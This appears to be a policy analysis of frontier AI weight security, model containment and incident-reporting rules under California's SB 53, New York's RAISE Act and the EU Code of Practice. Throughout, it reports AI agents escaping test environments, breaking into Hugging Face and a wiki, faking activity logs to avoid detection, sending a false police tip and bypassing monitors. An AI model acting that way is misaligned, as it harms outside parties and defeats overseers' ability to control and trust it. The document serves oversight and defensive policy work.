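In a penetration test, hired experts try to break in. Reaching the weights proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that this team could not reach them in the time allowed, from its starting point and under the agreed rules. A two-week test from outside the network reveals little about whether an employee with a login and a year to plan could steal the weights. In 2024 Anthropic planned tests that simulated insiders and compromised software suppliers, which would more closely resemble the attacks that matter.

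A better tester can also find weaknesses that an earlier test missed. Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters with people competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of questions and filters, and took one or two days where the people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it tested filters rather than weight security, but an old penetration test may be out of date for the same reason.

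An independent audit can establish whether staff follow the rules. Auditors usually check a sample of records, which works poorly when a single failure is enough for a theft. Suppose a company logged 5,000 accesses to its weights last year, and an auditor picks 60 at random and finds a valid approval for each. At 95% confidence, as many as 4.9% of the accesses, or about 240, could still have lacked approval. If only one access lacked approval, the auditor would have to check 4,750 records to have a 95% chance of finding it. For access to weights, the company should therefore have software check every record and ask the auditor to test the software, though this would still miss any access that was never logged.

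Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected to have outsiders validate its account of the threats, audit a sample of its controls and run broad tests with renowned experts. This combination is a good template because each check covers something the others miss. The 2026 policy includes a third-party review about once a year, but it covers only the main procedural commitments, so it can confirm that Anthropic published a report on time but not that its model weights are secure.

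A company that says it has been "independently audited" should be able to say who did the audit, which systems and dates the audit covered, what kind of attacker the testers imitated, and whether the company has fixed the problems they found.

### What a company can safely publish

Companies have good reason to keep some security information private, because a list of unpatched systems or the exact settings of an alarm would save an attacker weeks of work. Anthropic cut some material from its public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

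A company has little security reason to withhold which attackers it aims to stop, the general types of control it uses, its deadlines and the main audit findings. The public can use this information to judge whether the security goal is adequate and whether the company has met it, and a thief would learn little from it about how to get in. The company can give the detailed configurations, the location of the weights and any unfixed weaknesses to auditors and government officials instead.

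Anthropic has shown that this division is workable. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it published a report with sections on threat actors, selected controls and audits. Its February 2026 Risk Report also had a public section on notable controls protecting the model weights.

According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and hardware login keys, but redacted caveats to six of them without identifying which six. The redaction is defensible because naming the six would have pointed attackers to the weak points, but readers cannot assume that any one of the ten works without exceptions.

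A developer that admits a defence would not stop a leading state probably reveals little to such states, which can find this out for themselves, but it informs customers and legislators, who usually cannot.

### Keeping models in

Developers wrote their security policies mainly to prevent theft, but the risk that a model might escape on its own was already known. Stelling and colleagues use "containment" for measures against both theft and a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. The risk of escape became urgent in summer 2026, after models broke into outside systems during tests of their hacking ability.

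Some defences against weight theft do little to contain a model. Limiting outgoing data helps prevent theft because weights are large, but a model can attack a website by sending only a few short commands. The model also starts inside the system, with whatever access staff have given it. Blocking all outside connections helps with both problems.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how a large security effort had missed this problem. From early April, the company prioritised hardening its defences over other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported the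 transfer of engineers as one of the post's revelations, but the transfer began months before Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July. Anyone assessing a company's response to an incident should check which measures were already under way.

The effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. In the July cases, someone had mistakenly left internet access open in a partner's test environment. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and afterwards used automated monitoring that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. A search of recent internal tests found no model that had broken out of the company's isolated environments, though models had exploited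 some configuration errors.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to these practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before each one.
- Have the model look for ways out, under close human supervision, before the main test.
- Make sure the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere.
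- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the test as it runs, and stop it if the model goes outside those limits.

The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair for that period, since Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. In a later analysis, Anthropic conceded that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution, to see what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly.

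A commitment made in a blog post is weak because the company can quietly abandon it. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to keep to its description of a safeguard once it appears in a Risk Report, or to track and report significant departures. Readers can therefore check whether the August measures appear in the next Risk Report and remain in the one after.

OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in hacking. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. This made security a condition for using the model inside the company as well as for releasing it. Outsiders could check this only if OpenAI disclosed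 which work it had stopped and what evidence allowed the work to resume.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The framework must also cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. The law doesn't set a security level or specify which kinds of attacker developers must defend against.

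A developer must comply with the framework it publishes. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but say it is unclear what counts as one. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer wording such as "appropriate" to a specific promise, which a regulator could show the company had broken.

Anthropic keeps its plan for complying with SB 53, California's AI safety law, separate from its voluntary policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic says the plan also covers how it protects model weights. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not carry the same legal force, so a reader needs to check both documents.

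The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring adequate cybersecurity, not just a description of it. The duty covers models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure, and it applies even to companies that have not signed the Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to protect a model throughout its life against unauthorised access, release and theft. They must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including non-state outside groups, insiders and any others they expect. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

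METR (2025) interprets the Code as requiring companies to describe in their frameworks how they will meet these security commitments. Companies send the full framework to the EU's AI Office.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and that month it sent developers requests about their security practices. Officials can use such requests to obtain the configurations and full audit reports that a company has good reason to keep out of its public policy. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

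## What counts as a reportable incident, who must be told and by when

If a developer's security fails or its model gets out of a test environment, the developer has to work out whether it must tell a government and how soon. California, New York and Illinois mostly require a report only after someone has been harmed. The EU requires reports in more cases, especially from companies that have signed its Code of Practice.

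An incident report is a formal notification to a designated government body about a qualifying event, so the definition of "qualifying" largely determines what governments learn. Reporting differs from the information sharing that companies promised at the White House and in Seoul. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, describes sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and others.

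### The definition that three states share

The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
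- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

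Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits it, describing the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. The exception for tests covers only those designed to draw out deception, so a model that deceives its developer during an ordinary test of hacking skill can still trigger the duty to report.

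New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term in the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York's legislators had considered a much broader definition. San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the earlier New York bill covered the theft or "escape" of a model, and a spokesman for the bill's author said it could include events that had not yet led to harm.

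### The European definition

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
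- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to make an incident serious, and there is no minimum sum for property damage. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay.

The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. It also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights by a thief or by the model itself. The Act's list does not mention such breaches, so a company that has not signed the Code's safety chapter has more room to argue that it need not report them.

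### Recipients, deadlines and contents

New York's recipient and deadline below follow Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
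| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
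| Contents | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response so far; an analysis of the root cause later |
| What becomes public | Anonymised, combined information once a year | Annual reports from the office | No routine publication |

Illinois also requires companies to report incidents to the state, but a company there should check SB 315 itself for the deadline. Deadlines can differ even between states that define incidents the same way, as they do between New York and California.

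California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, including developers below the $500 million revenue threshold for some of the law's other duties. Members of the public can also file reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review the public's. The Office or the Attorney General may pass developers' reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. When the 24-hour deadline applies, the developer must tell an authority suited to the danger, such as the police. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the company whose systems a model has entered, although other laws or a contract may.

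The 24-hour rule applies only when a developer discovers that a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk to life, so the event must already meet that definition. Suppose a violent group steals a model's weights and the developer learns that it plans to use them in an attack next week. The theft has not yet killed or injured anyone, so it does not qualify, and SB 53 does not require the developer to warn anyone. The developer would presumably call the police anyway, but a law on emergencies should not depend on that.

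Outsiders can't obtain incident reports through California's public records law, because SB 53 exempts them. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law requires no published count before then. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

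### A theft and a break-in

Two hypothetical cases, neither of which injures anyone, show how much the definitions leave out. In the first, a criminal copies a frontier model's weights. In the second, a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent leaves the test environment and enters another company's systems.

| Rules | Theft of the weights | Break-in by the agent |
|---|---|---|
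| California, New York and Illinois | No report: a theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury" | Probably no report: loss of control must cause "death or bodily injury", and deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| EU AI Act alone | Doubtful: the theft would probably have to count as "serious harm to property" | Doubtful: the break-in would have to cause "serious harm to property" or another listed result |
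| EU Code of Practice | Report within 5 days, as a serious cybersecurity breach that includes the removal of weights | Report within 5 days if the cyberattack amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach |

If a person steals a model's weights, the theft would not qualify as a catastrophic risk that has materialised under SB 53, because the model itself has to do something dangerous. This holds even though the law counts intangible property as property and the developer might value the weights at more than $1 billion. If the model had instead copied itself out of the developer's systems, it would have evaded the developer's control. The state would then have to decide whether the developer had "lost" property that it still held a copy of.

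The break-in is harder to judge because the agent may have deceived its developer. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena examined this question in a real case, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They thought the agents had arguably used deception by getting round restrictions and trying to complete a test with stolen answers. On another reading, the agents had only used every available means to solve the task. The test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest element to prove was that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, because the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

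California reached the same practical result. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". According to Mission Local, METR's report later that month found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes deception easier to establish than at the hearing, but it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk.

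OpenAI notified EU authorities about the event, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. EU law may not have required the notification, because the Act regulates models that providers place on the European market, and a company could argue that the Act does not cover a model still being tested.

### When a company "discovers" an incident

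SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, but does not define discovery in its list of terms. A California Assembly staff analysis of the bill loosely described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", which would count from the event even if the company did not know about it.

Suppose an agent breaks into another company's systems on 1 March, and its developer takes the next two months to work out what happened. The right-hand column uses the 48-hour deadline that advisers to California's governor proposed in November 2026.

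| What the developer learns | Date | Deadline after 15 days | Deadline after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer notices unusual outgoing traffic | 20 March | 4 April | 22 March |
| Security staff trace the traffic to the company's agent | 10 April | 25 April | 12 April |
| Investigators find that the agent falsified its logs to avoid detection | 2 May | 17 May | 4 May |

A strict regulator could say the company discovered the incident on 20 March, when it had the first evidence. The company's lawyers could choose 2 May, since the event might be reportable only because of the agent's deception. They could even argue for a later date, when the company concludes that the event shows increased catastrophic risk. A 48-hour reporting period that starts on 2 May ends a month after a 15-day period that starts on 20 March, so legislators who want earlier reports need to define when the period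 starts as well as shorten it.

The Code of Practice deals with this better. Its reporting period starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. In the example, the five-day deadline would fall on 15 April, while the company was still investigating. New York's announced rule leaves more room for delay, despite its 72-hour limit, because the period starts only when the developer determines that an incident occurred.

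The choice of starting point also affects how outsiders judge a company. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Profitable Panic*, in the newsletter AI Central, reports that the company discovered this on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. TRT Haber, a Turkish broadcaster, counted from the event in *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* and accused the company of concealing it for more than two months. If AI Central's dates are right, the accusation of concealment is unfair for most of that time, but the slow detection is also a failure. Readers can tell slow detection from slow disclosure if a report says when the event happened, when the first sign of it appeared and when its cause was confirmed.

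### The argument for wider duties

Governments need incident reports most when they do not already know what happened. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials learn little from a law covering only mass deaths or enormous losses, because they would hear about those anyway. The deception category has a different defect, which is that a company may need to know whether its model really deceived it and whether the danger has grown before it can decide if an event qualifies. Establishing those facts is a large part of the purpose of an investigation.

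They propose requiring reports of information that would change how the public or the government understands the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security could all qualify. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even without harm. Evidence that a company lost control of a model or that the model deceived it should be enough to require a report, but shouldn't be necessary, because either may be hard to prove. They would also give an agency limited power to refine the list, since some events will become less informative once people understand them.

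GovAI similarly recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that the most serious ones be investigated independently. It also recommends rules on what data a developer must preserve. Without such rules, a company could file its report on time and still lack the logs that would explain what happened.

California began moving in this direction on 18 September 2026, when Governor Newsom ordered recommendations for changes to its AI safety laws. His order asked for a definition of critical safety incidents that includes "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). That change would cover the hypothetical break-in but not the theft, in which a human took the weights without the model's involvement. The theft arguably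 needs a report more urgently, because the developer cannot recall the stolen copy.

The state's announcement of the 18 November recommendations, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That is shorter than the 72 hours in the vetoed SB 1047, as summarised in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

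Legislators could not introduce bills to enact the proposals until they returned on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. SB 53's definition and 15-day deadline apply until a bill passes.

### Too many reports

Broader definitions could make the important reports harder to find. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most were not known to have caused tangible harm. If California received 20,000 reports in a year and officials spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 10,000 hours, or roughly five or six full-time staff. The state could afford that, but the staff would also need the skill to spot the few reports that matter.

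Ziosi and colleagues list the sorting of incident information among the design choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. One way to reduce the reporting load is to set different rules for different kinds of event. Georgetown University's CSET proposes compulsory reports for specified incidents and voluntary reports for others. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and would use regular summaries for much of what happens inside a company. California could require a prompt report for every theft of weights and every entry into an outsider's systems, and a quarterly total for attempts that the developer's safeguards stopped. Mother Jones notes that the companies themselves facilitate this kind of behaviour in safety tests, so excluding behaviour that a test was designed to provoke would probably remove many reports.

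Totals can mislead as well. Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a doubling of reported harms could mean that systems fail more often, that companies detect or report more failures, or that people use AI twice as much. Suppose one company reports 40 incidents in ten million agent tasks and another reports 20 in one million. The first has twice as many incidents but a fifth of the rate. SB 53 does not require any measure of use, and without one, readers will learn little from its annual reports about whether AI is becoming safer. Even if the reports included rates, a company that searched less thoroughly for failures would appear safer.

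Industry groups objected to the burden SB 53 would place on developers. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which said the bill would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of dealing with demonstrable harms. Real break-ins since then have made the risks much less hypothetical. The objection that reporting takes time still has some force, particularly for a 48-hour deadline, but a short notice takes far less time than a full investigation.

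### Different rules in different places

If California widened its definition, the three states would no longer share one. A company might then have to report an event to California that it could legally withhold from New York, while following a separate European timetable. It could deal with most of the difference by preparing one report that meets the widest definition and the shortest deadline. The extra work would fall mainly on companies large enough to train frontier models, so it is a weak reason to keep a definition that doesn't cover the theft of a model.

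SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead, if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. In September 2026, Random Lengths News reported that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. TRT Haber says a White House task force told the industry on 10 October to report cases of runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face consequences. Such an instruction gives companies less certainty than a statute, which would define which cases to report and give companies a way to challenge a decision.

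Two federal proposals would set a deadline for reporting incidents. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the deadline would be 15 days under a draft called the Great American AI Act and 72 hours under the later FRONTIER Act. The Great American AI Act would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised much of the draft but warned that the block would stop states from strengthening their frontier safety laws. A single national rule would be simpler, but if Congress copied California's present definition and blocked states from widening it, the reporting duty would not cover stolen weights anywhere in the country.

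*Regulating the Frontier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, argues for transparency over detailed rules. That argument supports a short notice for a broad class of events more than a long federal list of exact triggers, which would soon go out of date.

### Early reports that turn out to be wrong

A company that must report within 48 hours may blame the wrong model, mistake a software fault for deception, or overstate the harm. AI Central argues that several of the incidents that caused alarm in autumn 2026 proved less serious when examined. For example, a spam filter caught a false murder tip before anyone read it, and the Wikimedia Foundation confirmed that unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents had not changed any public-facing content.

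Officials may also act on an early report before anyone has checked it. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) criticised the federal government for reacting to new models case by case, without a clear standard or a predictable process. He argued that the United States had no reliable way to measure frontier AI risk and no institution built to act on it. Faster reporting of unconfirmed incidents could make these case-by-case reactions worse unless officials agree beforehand how to respond.

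Reporting in stages reduces both dangers. SB 53 already lets a developer amend its first report when it learns more, and the Code of Practice requires follow-up reports and a final one. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require only a bare notice at first, and the full account later, if quick reporting would interfere with containing an incident. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, may not need a rapid report. California's stricter 48-hour proposal seems reasonable only if the first notice can be a few lines that separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects.

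## Setting up a company's incident process

A company can meet a short reporting deadline only if its staff already know who examines a suspicious event, who is allowed to stop the model and who contacts the authorities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU Code, outlines an incident process. Staff detect an event, judge how severe it is, contain it, look for the root cause and work out whether a law requires a report. The framework refers to "response teams" but does not specify who makes each decision. OpenAI's internal response plan may specify this, but outsiders cannot check.

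### The steps and who decides

The table gives one workable division of duties. In a small company, one person can fill several roles, but whoever is responsible for launching the model should not grade the event's severity or decide whether to publish it, because they have a reason to want it to be minor.

| Step | Decision | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does this alert need a closer look? | Monitoring engineer on duty |
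| Internal report | Should the company open a case? | Safety officer on duty |
| Preserving evidence | Which records and model versions must staff keep? | Head of security |
| Grading | How bad was it, and how bad could it have been? | Incident commander |
| Containment | Should the model lose its tools or stop altogether? | Incident commander, without asking the product team |
| Notice | Whom must the company tell, and by when? | General counsel |
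| Investigation | What caused the event, and which safeguard should have caught it? | An investigator from outside the team that ran the model |
| Public report | What should the company publish, and when? | Head of safety, with appeals to a board committee |
| Checking the fix | Can the model go back into use? | A tester who did not build the fix |

OpenAI's sources for detecting incidents include automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Companies that sign the EU Code's safety chapter must also watch research papers and incident databases, and give users and outside developers a clear way to report problems. Automated alerts still need human review. OpenAI warns in *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, that its monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have responded earlier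 to some of the signals. Engineers therefore need a written rule for what to escalate, such as any unexplained connection to an outside system.

An internal report should take only a few minutes to write and include the time, the model, what the employee saw and whether it is still happening. The employee should not have to prove that the model misbehaved. The safety officer should reply with a decision and a reason, because staff who hear nothing back are likely to stop reporting.

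Many systems delete old logs automatically, so the head of security's first job is to suspend deletion. Staff should then save the exact model version, its instructions, written reasoning and tool use, and any messages between agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs, so the company also needs to keep a copy of the logs where its models cannot alter it.

The incident commander can grade an event on a simple scale:

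- Grade 1: someone outside the company suffered harm, or the weights left the company's control.
- Grade 2: the model entered an outside system or deceived staff, with no known harm.
- Grade 3: the model got past a control but stayed inside the company's systems.
- Grade 4: a safeguard stopped the attempt.

If the facts are unclear, the commander should start with the more serious grade and revise it later, because an event graded too mildly at first may never get the investigation that would reveal how serious it was.

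Shutting down an agent to contain an incident can destroy evidence, because it may erase what the agent was working on. If the agent is harming someone, the incident commander should stop it immediately. Otherwise, staff can cut its outside connections and copy its current state before shutting it down.

The general counsel should keep a list of the legal deadlines in each jurisdiction and count them from the earliest plausible date of discovery. A company whose model has entered someone else's system should also tell that system's owner straight away, even if no law requires it, so that the owner can change passwords and look for damage.

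The investigator has to explain both why the model acted as it did and why the controls failed. OpenAI commits to a written retrospective only "if needed", but a company should require one for every Grade 1 or Grade 2 event. It helps to have outsiders check the findings of a serious investigation. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face break-in, using advisers that included the security firm CrowdStrike.

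OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of containing a problem and testing the fix. Staff using a new long-running model internally saw failures that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

A few clean runs don't show that a fix worked, just as a few failed attempts don't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model misbehaved in 2% of runs before the fix, the tester needs 149 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. The tester should also vary the task, since the model may have learned to avoid only the exact behaviour that staff caught.

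### OpenAI's misalignment framework

OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September 2026, after criticism of its silence about an earlier event. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the episode also did not clearly fit the EU Code's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

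In OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company introduced a way to track, investigate and disclose such cases, along with six first reports. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. They assign the case to one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe:

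| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, usually involving outsiders | No fixed date |

Technical staff at OpenAI decide whether to publish an incident report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take the matter to senior leadership. A published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next.

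OpenAI may publish before it has explained or fixed the behaviour. EdexLive's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes OpenAI admitting that it had often waited until it could combine several cases or include them in a system card. The oldest case in the first six reports dates from October 2025, about 11 months before the public learned of it. OpenAI argued that early reports could help other developers spot the same problem as their models reach similar abilities.

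That argument is convincing for most misbehaviour. Publishing an unfixed software flaw can help attackers exploit it, but attackers gain little from learning that a model sometimes hides its mistakes. Some cases, however, reveal a way past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI allows security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations to delay publication of the details.

The framework's main weakness is that its deadlines favor the simplest cases over the most serious. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the track for larger investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework would therefore have set no publication date for the event that OpenAI called its most severe of this kind. The company may issue an early notice in such cases but does not promise one. A stronger policy would require a short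 public notice within six business days of opening any serious case, followed by monthly updates.

OpenAI can also largely decide what to publish. It defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, a definition that could cover many trivial errors. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that the company does not have to publish every unusual output. OpenAI says it favours transparency when it is unsure how much an event matters, and it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

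Until OpenAI does, outsiders cannot tell whether it has wrongly withheld a case. OpenAI said the first six reports were not a full account of known cases and did not show how often misalignment occurs. It could make its decisions easier to judge by publishing how many cases employees flagged, how many it investigated, and how many it decided not to disclose and why.

### Three kinds of report

Companies publish three kinds of report that people often confuse:

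| Kind | What went wrong | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse report | A person used the model to cause harm, for example to run a scam | Ban the account and improve detection |
| Software-vulnerability report | Someone found a flaw that an attacker could exploit | Repair the software, then publish the details |
| Report on a model's own behaviour | The model did something that neither its developer nor its user intended | Change the training, access or monitoring |

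A company may have to deal with misuse, a security flaw and deception by an AI agent in the same incident. For example, a criminal could use a flaw to take over an agent, and the agent could then hide its actions from its developer.

A company may publish many reports on misuse without revealing how its models behave on their own. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found eight OpenAI reports on malicious use since February 2024 but no framework for reporting serious incidents. Vulnerability programmes have a similar limit because they depend mostly on problems found by outsiders, who cannot see a model that only the company's staff use.

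### What the other companies have published

The table uses the institute's comparison, updated with OpenAI's 2026 documents. "None found" means the institute had found nothing by November 2025. The comparison did not cover Microsoft, so the Microsoft row relies on other public information.

| Developer | Misuse reports | Incident process | Notice to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight, February 2024 to October 2025 | Response plan; misalignment framework (September 2026) | As laws require; proposals for reporting to the US government in progress |
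| Anthropic | March and August 2025 | None found | Promised to tell a US agency if a model needed protection above its ASL-2 standard |
| Google DeepMind | January 2025 | None found | Aims to share information if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
| Meta | Regular reports on its social platforms, none on frontier models | None found | None found |
| Microsoft | Findings on state-linked hackers, with OpenAI, February 2024 | Not assessed | Not assessed |
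| xAI | None found | None found | None found |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | None listed | Says it has an emergency plan, a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster | Chinese rules; says it has 24-hour contacts at government agencies |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | None listed | None listed | Chinese rules |

The entries for the American companies are probably out of date, because SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to explain in their published frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI wrote for California are therefore better sources for assessing those companies. Even so, The Indian Express reported that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had all disclosed misalignment incidents months after they happened.

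Chinese rules require providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content and to report both the content and any misuse by users to the authorities. The institute noted that these rules deal with information control and have no direct link to catastrophic risks. They might not apply to an agent that escapes from a test without producing unlawful content.

Zhipu AI gave the institute the most specific answers about emergencies, although it had published no safety framework. It said it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this in the past year and had run at least one live emergency drill. These answers are unverified, but an auditor could check the arrangements they describe, such as a named commander and a completed drill. OpenAI gave a real example, its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering.

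### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier models. The agreement covers flaws such as ways around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as weapons, hacking and autonomy.

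Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, including improving evaluations, safeguards and incident response plans. The Forum also set up legal and technical measures to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief presents the agreement's narrow scope as a strength, because the information goes to the people working on safety and security.

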